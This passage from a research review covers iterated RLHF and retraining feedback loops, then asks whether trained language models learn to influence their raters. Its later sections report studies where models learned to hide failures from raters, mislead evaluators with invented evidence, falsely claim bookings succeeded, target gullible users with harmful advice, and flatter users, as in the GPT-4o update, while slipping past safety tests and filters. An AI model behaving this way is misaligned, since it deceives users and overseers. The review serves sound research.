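
Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested such choices on a small, 410-million-parameter language model over four rounds of RLHF, repeating most set-ups with eight random seeds. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the better answer in each pair, and a new 70-million-parameter reward model was trained on those labels. The gold model's scores also served as the measure of true quality.

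| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train on | The latest round, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything | Everything worked best |
| Which reward model to optimise | The latest, an average of all, the lowest score from any of them, or one model with averaged parameters | Little difference with small reward models |
| Where each policy starts | The original fine-tuned model, the last policy, or a point between the two | The original was most reliable |

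After a single round, the policy's true score fell below zero once its KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds with a fresh start each time, scores stayed positive even at high divergence with every method of combining the data. Using the comparisons from every round gave the clearest advantage at divergences between 50 and 200. By the fourth round, this meant training on four times as many comparisons as using only the latest round's, so some of the advantage probably comes from the extra data.

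Starting from the last policy was risky, because a policy that had over-optimised a faulty reward model seldom recovered. The average true score with this starting point did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting between the two policies gave steady improvement, but the worst runs still did not recover. Wolf and colleagues found that, with reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the models' scores or taking the lowest gave results close to those from pooling all the data.

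Most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. This is good evidence that fresh feedback helps when the judge never changes, but it doesn't establish that the process converges. Wolf and colleagues explain that the theorem's guarantee of linear convergence, in which the error shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each round, doesn't apply to their system. The reward model affects the next dataset through a policy trained by reinforcement learning. A slight change in the reward model can change the best policy a great deal, so no small $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move. A stronger KL penalty would make the policy less sensitive to such changes, as it does in Alice's example, but it would also limit how much the policy could improve.

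Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining can reinforce the errors it is supposed to fix. Ordinary training treats the reward model as fixed, although the policy's answers will help to determine the next one. They show that a policy which took this into account would maximise

$$\tilde r(x, y) = r(x, y) + \langle \bar g,\, I(x, y) \rangle.$$

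Here $r$ is the current reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The vector $I$ describes how one more judgment of that answer would change the reward model's settings, and $\bar g$ describes how the policy's average reward depends on those settings. In the simplified form that was tested, the second term lowers the scores of answers the reward model overrates and raises the scores of answers it underrates.

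With simulated preferences and a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the corrected policy beat the ordinary one on 440 of 817 test questions, lost on 256 and tied on the rest. But this version used the simulated judge while choosing answers, which ordinary training did not do. A second version estimated the errors from how the reward model's scores had changed since its last update. It won on 242 questions and lost on 201, which is much weaker evidence that the correction helps. In smaller simulations, the failure was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true preferences, like Alice's straight line. A larger reward model made ordinary retraining work much better.

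This remedy works in these experiments, though it may seem to conflict with the designs that stop an agent from considering its effect on later rewards. It works because the policy can affect which answers the judge sees but not what the judge prefers. If the policy could flatter Alice into giving higher ratings, the correction would treat those ratings as the truth and favour any flattery that the reward model had not yet learned to reward.

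### What retraining preserves

Perdomo's theorem requires the model's influence to be small. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, published in July, shows what can survive when it is large. He assumes that each item's average outcome has a part that doesn't depend on the model, called the stable signal, and a part proportional to the model's last prediction. For a video, the signal might be its quality, and the rest might come from how prominently the platform displays it. If $s$ is the signal, $b$ the strength of the feedback and $f_t$ the prediction in round $t$, retraining gives

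$$f_{t+1} = \frac{s + b f_t}{1 + \delta}.$$

The penalty $\delta$ discourages large predictions. If $|b| < 1 + \delta$, the predictions converge to $s/(1 + \delta - b)$. Otherwise, they converge only if they start at the fixed point. The meal example has this form, with $s = 2$, $b = 0.5$ and no penalty. The version with $b = 1.2$ diverged, but adding a penalty of 1 makes its prediction settle at 2.5. That prediction is stable but wrong, because diners who see it rate the dish 5 on average.

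The numbers change, but the ranking of items by their signals stays the same. A second dish with a signal of 1 would settle at 1.25 and stay below the first. If a platform needs only the ranking, it can rescale the predictions to a standard size after every round, and Hardt proves that this recovers the ranking no matter how strong the positive feedback is. Strong feedback makes the process slow. If the model's influence counts for nine times as much as the signal, the guaranteed reduction in error (measured by an angle between the predictions and the signal) is only about a tenth each round.

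Under the same assumptions, developers can estimate the signal without switching the model off. In the meal example, the predictions rise from 2 to 3 and then to 3.5. The second rise is half the first, so the feedback strength is 0.5 and the signal is $3 - 0.5 \times 2 = 2$. This would let the service discover that ratings had doubled. The method fails if diners' tastes are also drifting for other reasons, because the rises then have two causes.

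Retraining is guaranteed to preserve the ranking only if the feedback is equally strong for every item. Suppose lentils have a signal of 2 and a feedback strength of 0.2, while crisps have a signal of 1 and a feedback strength of 0.8. Without a penalty, lentils settle at 2.5 and crisps at 5, so the ranking reverses. Under Hardt's equations, which also cover this case, the stable predictions need not follow the signal.

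The signal may also differ from what people value. Alice assumes that a plan without a salt figure is low in salt. That habit doesn't depend on the model, so it would be part of the signal, and retraining would preserve it along with her real preferences. Hardt's results show that the signal can survive a model's influence, but we need separate evidence that it is worth following.

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained on a mix of their own output and fresh human writing. If 10% of each training set is fresh, the gap between the model and human writing shrinks by 10% each round. If developers also keep all the old data, the gap shrinks much more slowly, and halving it eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds. These results assume unlimited data, perfect fitting, and human writing that stays the same, although people who read a model's output every day may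 start to write like it.

### When preferences move with the model

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let the people change too. In each round, a model generates several candidates and users pick the one they like best. Developers then train the next model on the picks, which may be mixed with a fixed set of reference data. Meanwhile, users' preferences drift towards whatever the new model produces. If $p_t(x)$ is the share of the model's output that is of type $x$, and $w_t$ is a vector of preferences over features, then

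$$p_{t+1}(x) = \eta\,H_t(x)\,p_t(x) + (1 - \eta)\,q(x), \qquad w_{t+1} = (1 - \kappa)\,w_t + \kappa\,\bar\varphi(p_{t+1}).$$

Here $\eta$ is the share of training data that users picked, $H_t(x)$ is the factor by which their picks raise or lower the share of type $x$, and $q(x)$ is that type's share of the reference data. The vector $\bar\varphi$ is the average features of the model's output, and $\kappa$ sets how fast preferences follow them.

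Without reference data, repeated retraining can turn a slight preference into a dominant one. Suppose a recipe generator starts with equal numbers of salads and burgers, and users' preference weights are 0.6 for salads and 0.4 for burgers. If users choose from many candidates and fairly consistently pick what they prefer, as in the paper's main experiments, the share of salads rises to 73%, 88% and 95% over three rounds. With the weights reversed, burgers would take over instead. Wei and colleagues prove that every type of output has an equilibrium in which the model produces only that type and users' preferences match it completely. A system that starts close enough to one of these equilibria ends there, provided that no other type has the same features. Users surveyed at that point would be satisfied whichever type had taken over.

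With enough reference data, the system settles on the same equilibrium wherever it starts. Wei and colleagues prove this when $\eta(L_p + 2L_w) < 1$, where $L_p$ and $L_w$ limit how strongly one round's picks respond to changes in the model and in preferences. They also tested an image generator on ten classes of picture, with and without reference data. When all the training data came from the picks of simulated users who initially preferred aeroplanes, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95% in 20 rounds. Users who initially preferred cats drove the model towards cats. When 90% of the data came from an evenly balanced reference set, all ten classes stayed close to equal shares, whether users initially preferred aeroplanes or cats.

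The proof doesn't cover that second result. With the paper's formulas for $L_p$ and $L_w$ and the choice rule in these runs, the condition would allow fewer than one picked image in ten billion, while the experiment used one in ten. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their limits are worst-case figures. The experiment therefore suggests that reference data can stabilise the system well beyond what they have proved, at least when preferences follow this equation. The equation represents everyone's preferences by a single vector, which moves towards whatever the model shows and never away from it.

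Even a unique equilibrium depends on the reference data, so whoever selects those data partly determines what users will come to want. Wei and colleagues treat this as a design problem. They looked for the smallest reference set that would keep each of four classes of picture above 8% of the output, and found one that made up only a third of the training data. An evenly balanced reference set that made up half the data left all four classes below 8%.

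### Performative reinforcement learning

The models so far mostly concern how people respond to what they are shown. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, consider policies that act over many steps. Such a policy can change both the rewards people give and the consequences of each action. If Alice gets used to having her dinners planned, she may rate the plans differently and also stop shopping for herself, which makes a bad plan worse for her. A stable policy is the best one for the environment that its own use creates. Repeated training reaches such a policy if both kinds of change are smooth and the objective includes enough regularisation, here a penalty that keeps the policy from changing too abruptly.

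People usually take time to adjust to a new policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank et al., 2024) models an environment that depends on its own past as well as on the current policy. In this setting, ratings collected soon after a policy is released may come from people who are still adapting to it.

Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, drops the smoothness conditions and considers random mixtures of policies. Some mixture is always locally stable, meaning that no change of behaviour looks worthwhile when each situation is weighted by how often the current policies reach it. But a completely different policy might still do much better in the same environments. For instance, if a benefit comes only after a sequence of ten particular steps, the tenth step gets almost no weight when the current policies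 rarely get past the first. Mandal proves that in some environments no mixture is stable against every alternative policy. The obstacle is change in the consequences of actions. If these don't change much, mixtures can come close to full stability however the rewards change.

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, object that stability is the wrong target, because a stable policy can get much less reward than the optimal one. In their simulation, with five states and four actions, repeated retraining never changed the starting policy, which chose all actions equally often and was already stable. Their algorithm, which estimates how reward changes when the environment responds to the policy, found better policies. It provably reaches the optimum if the regularisation is strong compared with the policy's effect on the environment.

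If the rewards come from people, the performatively optimal policy may be worse for them than a stable one. Suppose Bob objects to conspiracy content until it converts him. Leaving him alone is stable, because he would still object to the content. Showing him the content at every step is also stable once he believes it. Over a long period, though, the performatively optimal policy is to convert him, because he gives higher scores once converted. Repeated retraining that starts by leaving him alone would continue to do so, whereas an algorithm that searches for the optimum would move towards converting him.

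### Evidence from real people

Almost all the evidence on repeated retraining comes from proofs and simulations. Perdomo and colleagues used real credit records, but a formula determined how loan applicants responded to the model. In the RLHF experiments, other models supplied the preferences, and in Wei and colleagues' experiments, an equation changed them. That paper also cites studies in which biased writing assistants shifted people's opinions. These studies support the assumption that preferences change, but they don't show how fast preferences change or whether the changes follow that equation.

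The field experiment on X measured changes in real people's views, but it compared two feeds and did not follow a model through successive rounds of training on its users' responses. To estimate $\varepsilon$ for a real system, developers could give randomly chosen groups different versions of a model and measure how far the groups' ratings diverge. They would also need a group that goes without the model for several rounds. Without that group, they might miss a rise in ratings shared by all the others, because each new version would still look accurate.

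## Do trained language models learn to influence the people who rate them?

When a language model gets higher ratings after training, its answers may have improved, or it may have become better at winning approval. Researchers can tell the two apart only if they have another measure of quality, such as an answer key. Most of their experiments cover a single answer or a short conversation, so the results can show that a model influences ratings, but not that it causes lasting changes in people's beliefs or preferences.

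### Raters who see only part of what happened

If raters see only part of what an agent did, RLHF trains it to do whatever looks best to them. Let $G(s)$ be the true value of a course of events $s$, let $o(s)$ be what the rater sees of it, and let $B(s' \mid o)$ be the probability she gives to $s'$ after seeing $o$. Lang and colleagues show that, given enough comparisons, the reward model learns

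$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\, G(s').$$

Suppose Alice asks an assistant to install a program, and half of its attempts succeed. A success is worth 5 to her, and she always sees it. A failure with a visible error message is worth −2. A failure that the assistant hides is worth −6, because she will lose hours to it later. Not trying is worth 0. After a hidden failure or no attempt, her screen shows nothing. The behavior RLHF produces depends on how likely she thinks a hidden failure is when she sees nothing.

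| Policy | True value | Learned score if she thinks 20% | Learned score if she thinks 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try, and show any error | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Try, and hide any error | −0.5 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Don't try | 0 | −1.2 | −3.0 |

If Alice puts the chance of a hidden failure at 20%, training favours hiding errors, which is the worst policy for her. Training favours showing errors only if she puts that chance above one third. Lang and colleagues call the first result deceptive inflation, meaning that the learned policy looks better to the rater than the truly best policy does and makes her overestimate its results by more on average.

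Too much suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose a second program has the same odds but prints nothing when it installs correctly, unless the assistant asks for a detailed log. Reading the log lowers the value of a success from 5 to 4. The best policy is to install quietly, which is worth 1.5. But if Alice thinks a blank screen means success only 10% of the time, quiet installation gets a learned score of −0.75 and the detailed log gets 1, so the assistant produces the log. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the agent gives up real value to stop the rater from underestimating it. If Alice instead thinks a blank screen means success half the time, the best-scoring policy is not to attempt the installation.

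Lang and colleagues study the case where events fully determine what the rater sees. They prove that if RLHF's best policy is suboptimal under the true objective, and the truly best policy is suboptimal under RLHF's objective, then RLHF's policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

One remedy is to build the rater's beliefs into the reward model. In four small simulations where the researchers knew those beliefs exactly, this produced the best policy three times. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had set errors to be hidden, so the rater's choices could not reveal how much she valued each case. Developers don't know real raters' beliefs this precisely, but small mistakes about them do little harm if correct beliefs would have been enough to recover the rater's values.

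### Raters with little time

Real raters can miss errors even when everything is on the screen. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models learn to exploit this through ordinary training. The study used two models with about 7 billion parameters each, small and old by today's standards. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve difficult coding problems.

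They trained the question-answering model in two separate runs, one with a reward model fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments and the other with a reward model fitted to votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. There were too few human judgments of programs to fit a reward model. In a pilot study, people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so a program received a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

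Then 35 experienced readers judged answers, with up to three minutes for each answer, and 10 engineering and computer science students judged programs, with up to ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. The last column of the table covers only problems that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
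|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. After training, the first model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, including statistics. The second wrote programs that were harder to read, and its faulty programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they had not become careless. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward, accuracy rose and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

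In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attribute much of this to faults in the training code. The code cut the passages so short that, by their estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model saw the question, the options and the argument, but none of the passage. The policy therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so training could do little except make the arguments sound more convincing. In the coding task, the cuts affected about a third of the problems.

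They repeated the Chatbot Arena run with full passages for both models, a newer policy model and a prompt to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original study. They then cut the passages again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The full passages account for most of the gain in accuracy, while the new model or prompt seems to have been enough to stop the decline.

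Wen's team told the critics that the limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators can't read everything either. That is a fair reason to limit what the reward model saw, but it doesn't justify cutting the policy's text, since developers wouldn't normally hide a passage from the model that has to answer questions about it.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with people or retrain the models in the other two set-ups. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates a reason to mislead. The original human results still show that a model can become much more convincing without becoming more accurate if its reward can't detect errors, but those results are weak evidence that this happens in RLHF when both models have the information they need.

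### Training on simulated thumbs

A model usually has no information about a paid rater, but it may have a lot about a user who rates it during a conversation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers train a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from such users. They started mainly from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be safe.

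In each round, the current model talked to users played by another language model, which also rated its answers. A training method called KTO, which learns from single rated answers instead of pairs, then made highly rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The updated model held the next round of conversations. The experiment used four settings.

| Setting | Why a bad answer could get a good rating | What the model learned |
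|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants support for something harmful, such as drug use or theft | To encourage it |
| Booking | The user can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | A user who makes the harmful choice enjoys it at first and gives later messages higher ratings | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
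| Politics | The user likes to hear agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. When the researchers had one trained model write out its reasoning before answering, the model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

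At first, every simulated user could be won over this way. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement while still giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

So few users are enough because harmful encouragement can greatly raise the ratings in their conversations. Suppose these users rate harmful encouragement 1 and good advice −1, and everyone else does the opposite. Giving everyone good advice averages $0.98 - 0.02 = 0.96$, while a model that can tell the two groups apart averages 1. The overall gain is only 0.04, but in the 2%'s conversations, switching to encouragement raises the rating from −1 to 1. If those conversations contain some distinguishing cue, training can change the model's behaviour there without changing it elsewhere. In the main version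 the cue was a hint that the user was gullible or depended on the chatbot, but the researchers found that the exact cue didn't matter.

Standard safety tests mostly missed the problem. Williams and colleagues used published tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Even when all users rewarded harmful answers during training, the trained models often scored close to the original model. When only 2% of users did, the difference disappeared. A test made up of general questions is unlikely to contain the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour.

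### Why the safeguards only partly worked

Williams and colleagues first mixed standard safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data, probably because a model can behave well on those examples and still respond harmfully to the particular users who reward it for doing so. The added data improved scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

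They also used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but it failed in two ways. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter detected most of the harmful conversations, but the trained model still learned from borderline ones that passed and went on to produce answers that the filter would have removed. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from learning to lie about bookings, but the model learned instead to discourage users from booking at all, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

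Removing a conversation takes away the reward for what the model did in it but doesn't train the model to stop doing it. Williams and colleagues therefore tried using the removed conversations as negative examples, but no version of the filter was clearly the best. Negative examples also can't help if the filter doesn't detect the harm.

No real person gave any of these ratings, and Williams and colleagues concede that the users in the risky-choice setting are unrealistic. They reply that only a small minority of real users would have to reward harmful answers for their result to hold. Testing the method on real people would be expensive and might be unethical. Williams and colleagues also cite Wen's study as evidence from real people, but later criticism of that study has weakened this support. Carroll is an author of both the criticism and the Williams study.

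The reply is convincing about what training does when some ratings reward harm. It doesn't show how many real users would give such ratings, or for what behavior. Commercial developers also combine user ratings with other rewards, and these might outweigh the ratings.

### The GPT-4o update

In one case, the other rewards apparently did not stop a model from learning to please its users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started to withdraw it on 28 April.

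OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that several changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", which probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. In some cases, the model's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse.

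User ratings also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its standard tests looked good. Some expert testers thought the behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the users' positive response. OpenAI was therefore checking the model partly with the same kind of signal that had helped train it. If users reward flattery, such a trial will make a flattering model look like an improvement.

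This is the best-documented case of sycophancy reaching many users after training on user ratings. It is less clear how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and the update changed several things at once, including memory and the training data.

In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give far more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people soon tire of, but it could also favour a model that makes its users easier to satisfy, as can happen with recommender systems that optimise over a longer horizon.

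### Training on live feedback

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a more controlled comparison of three versions of a chatbot. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a user would leave a Love Reaction on a message, and gave this prediction no, moderate or heavy weight when training the versions. They randomly assigned real users to the versions, and each version received at least a million prompts.

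More weight brought more Love Reactions, as the reward model had predicted. The training seemed mainly to change the chatbot's personality, but the version with the heaviest weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily. The experiment is good evidence that training on real users' reactions can increase those reactions, and that giving them too much weight produces behaviour the developers don't want. The number of reactions doesn't show whether users were better off, or whether the chatbot had changed their minds about anything.

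The coding model Composer also learns from live users, and Cursor tests each retrained version for serious regressions before releasing it. According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's results, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

Composer made broken tool calls and asked needless questions. These known faults kept it from attempting work that might have earned a bad score, but they did not make users think better of bad code. Programmers often find out quickly whether code works, so misleading them probably brings less reward than it would in a conversation about their relationships or politics.

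### How much sycophancy comes from ratings?

Many researchers attribute sycophancy to training on human preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* by measuring sycophancy in three families of open models at each stage of training. The models learned to imitate example answers before preference training began, and the table shows their sycophancy scores just before and just after preference training.

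| Test | SmolLM3, 3 billion parameters | OLMo 3, 7 billion | Tülu 3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer under pressure | 53.4%, 48.0% | 60.5%, 63.8% | 50.9%, 45.1% |
| Agrees with the user's opinions | 91.8%, 91.8% | 79.6%, 81.8% | 84.8%, 92.0% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 76.6%, 74.2% | 83.9%, 87.9% | 74.5%, 73.7% |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The largest rise in OLMo 3's agreement with opinions, 11.7 points, came in a later training stage that used automatically checkable rewards. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model learned to please its raters.

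These results don't rule out human preferences as a cause of sycophancy. Much of the example data came from larger models that had already gone through preference training and may have passed on their sycophancy. Yang and colleagues also found that a pattern of internal activity linked to sycophancy was stronger on average for preferred answers than for rejected ones in all three families. The preference stages they studied used prepared sets of comparisons, whereas the experiments with live or simulated users repeatedly trained models on reactions to their own behaviour, which gives a model more chances to learn what gets approval.

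Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure sycophancy. A suggestion such as "I think the answer is B" changes a model's answer only if it outweighs the model's existing preference for another answer. If training strengthens that preference, the model will change its answer less often, even though it gives the suggestion as much weight as before.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five lineages, measuring how much they deferred to suggestions in the prompt separately from how often they gave up answers after an objection. Models already deferred to suggestions before they had any training as assistants, and they deferred more to a professor's opinion than to an unreliable person's. At that stage, they mostly kept their answers after a bare objection such as "Are you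 sure? I don't think that's right". Every version with later training gave up correct answers more often than the model it came from.

Yang found that even the early models gave in at high rates, but the test used a series of increasingly elaborate rebuttals, ending with citations. Yao's results suggest that later training teaches models to yield to an objection. They don't show that human ratings were the cause, because this training also teaches models to imitate example answers.

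### What raters reward

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) graded how far answers agreed with the user in three collections of human comparisons. In HH-RLHF, published by Anthropic, people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user 35.5% of the time and the one that agreed less 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection from five countries designed to capture diverse values.

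Some of this preference is harmless, because a good answer should agree with a user who is right. The collections differed most on claims that should have been corrected. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The choice of raters, questions and instructions can therefore determine whether the data reward or penalise inappropriate agreement.

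As with the strained raters, strong optimisation can turn a weak preference into a large change in behaviour. Excluding ties, the HH-RLHF raters chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time. If a model chose evenly between two otherwise equal answers, training on that preference with a KL penalty weight of 0.1 would make it choose the more agreeable one about 97% of the time. The small changes in Yang's table suggest that training usually shifts behaviour much less than this, probably because answers differ in many other ways that also affect their scores.

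Developers can introduce the same pressure without human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with an automated judge whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a model whose judge was told to play those values down. They had deliberately picked values likely to have this effect, and emphasising values picked at random sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

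Information about the user also affects a model's answers after training has ended. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. No reward depended on those users' ratings, so an answer tailored to please someone does not by itself show that a model has learned, as Williams's models did, to target people for approval.

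### Lasting influence on people

Wen's evaluators accepted wrong answers while rating them, but the study didn't test whether they still believed those answers a week later. Yang and colleagues cite other studies in which sycophantic models made people less inclined to act considerately towards others, more dependent on the model, and more extreme and overconfident in their opinions. These effects can do harm whether or not they raise ratings. The studies also don't show that training rewarded the models for these effects, because it may have reinforced agreeable answers only for the immediate approval they received.

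An experiment could test whether a sycophantic model changes its users' standards or only earns higher ratings under the standards they already have. Suppose one randomly chosen group uses a sycophantic model for a month and rates its answers 4.2 out of 5 on average, while another group uses an ordinary model and rates its answers 3.8. Both groups then rate the same new answers from a third model. If their ratings are similar, the sycophantic model earned its higher ratings without changing its users' standards. If the first group gives lower ratings than the second to answers that correct a user's mistake, its standards have changed, and a reward model fitted to its ratings would favour agreement even more. Repeating the comparison some months later would show whether the change had lasted.

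Developers could test whether training reinforces such changes by training one copy of a model on immediate ratings and another on ratings that users give much later. Changing users would do more to raise the second copy's reward. Williams and colleagues ran a similar small-scale test with simulated users, counting rewards over up to ten steps of a conversation instead of one or two. They saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour, but the longer-span training was unstable, so the method may have been too weak to find strategies that take that long to work.
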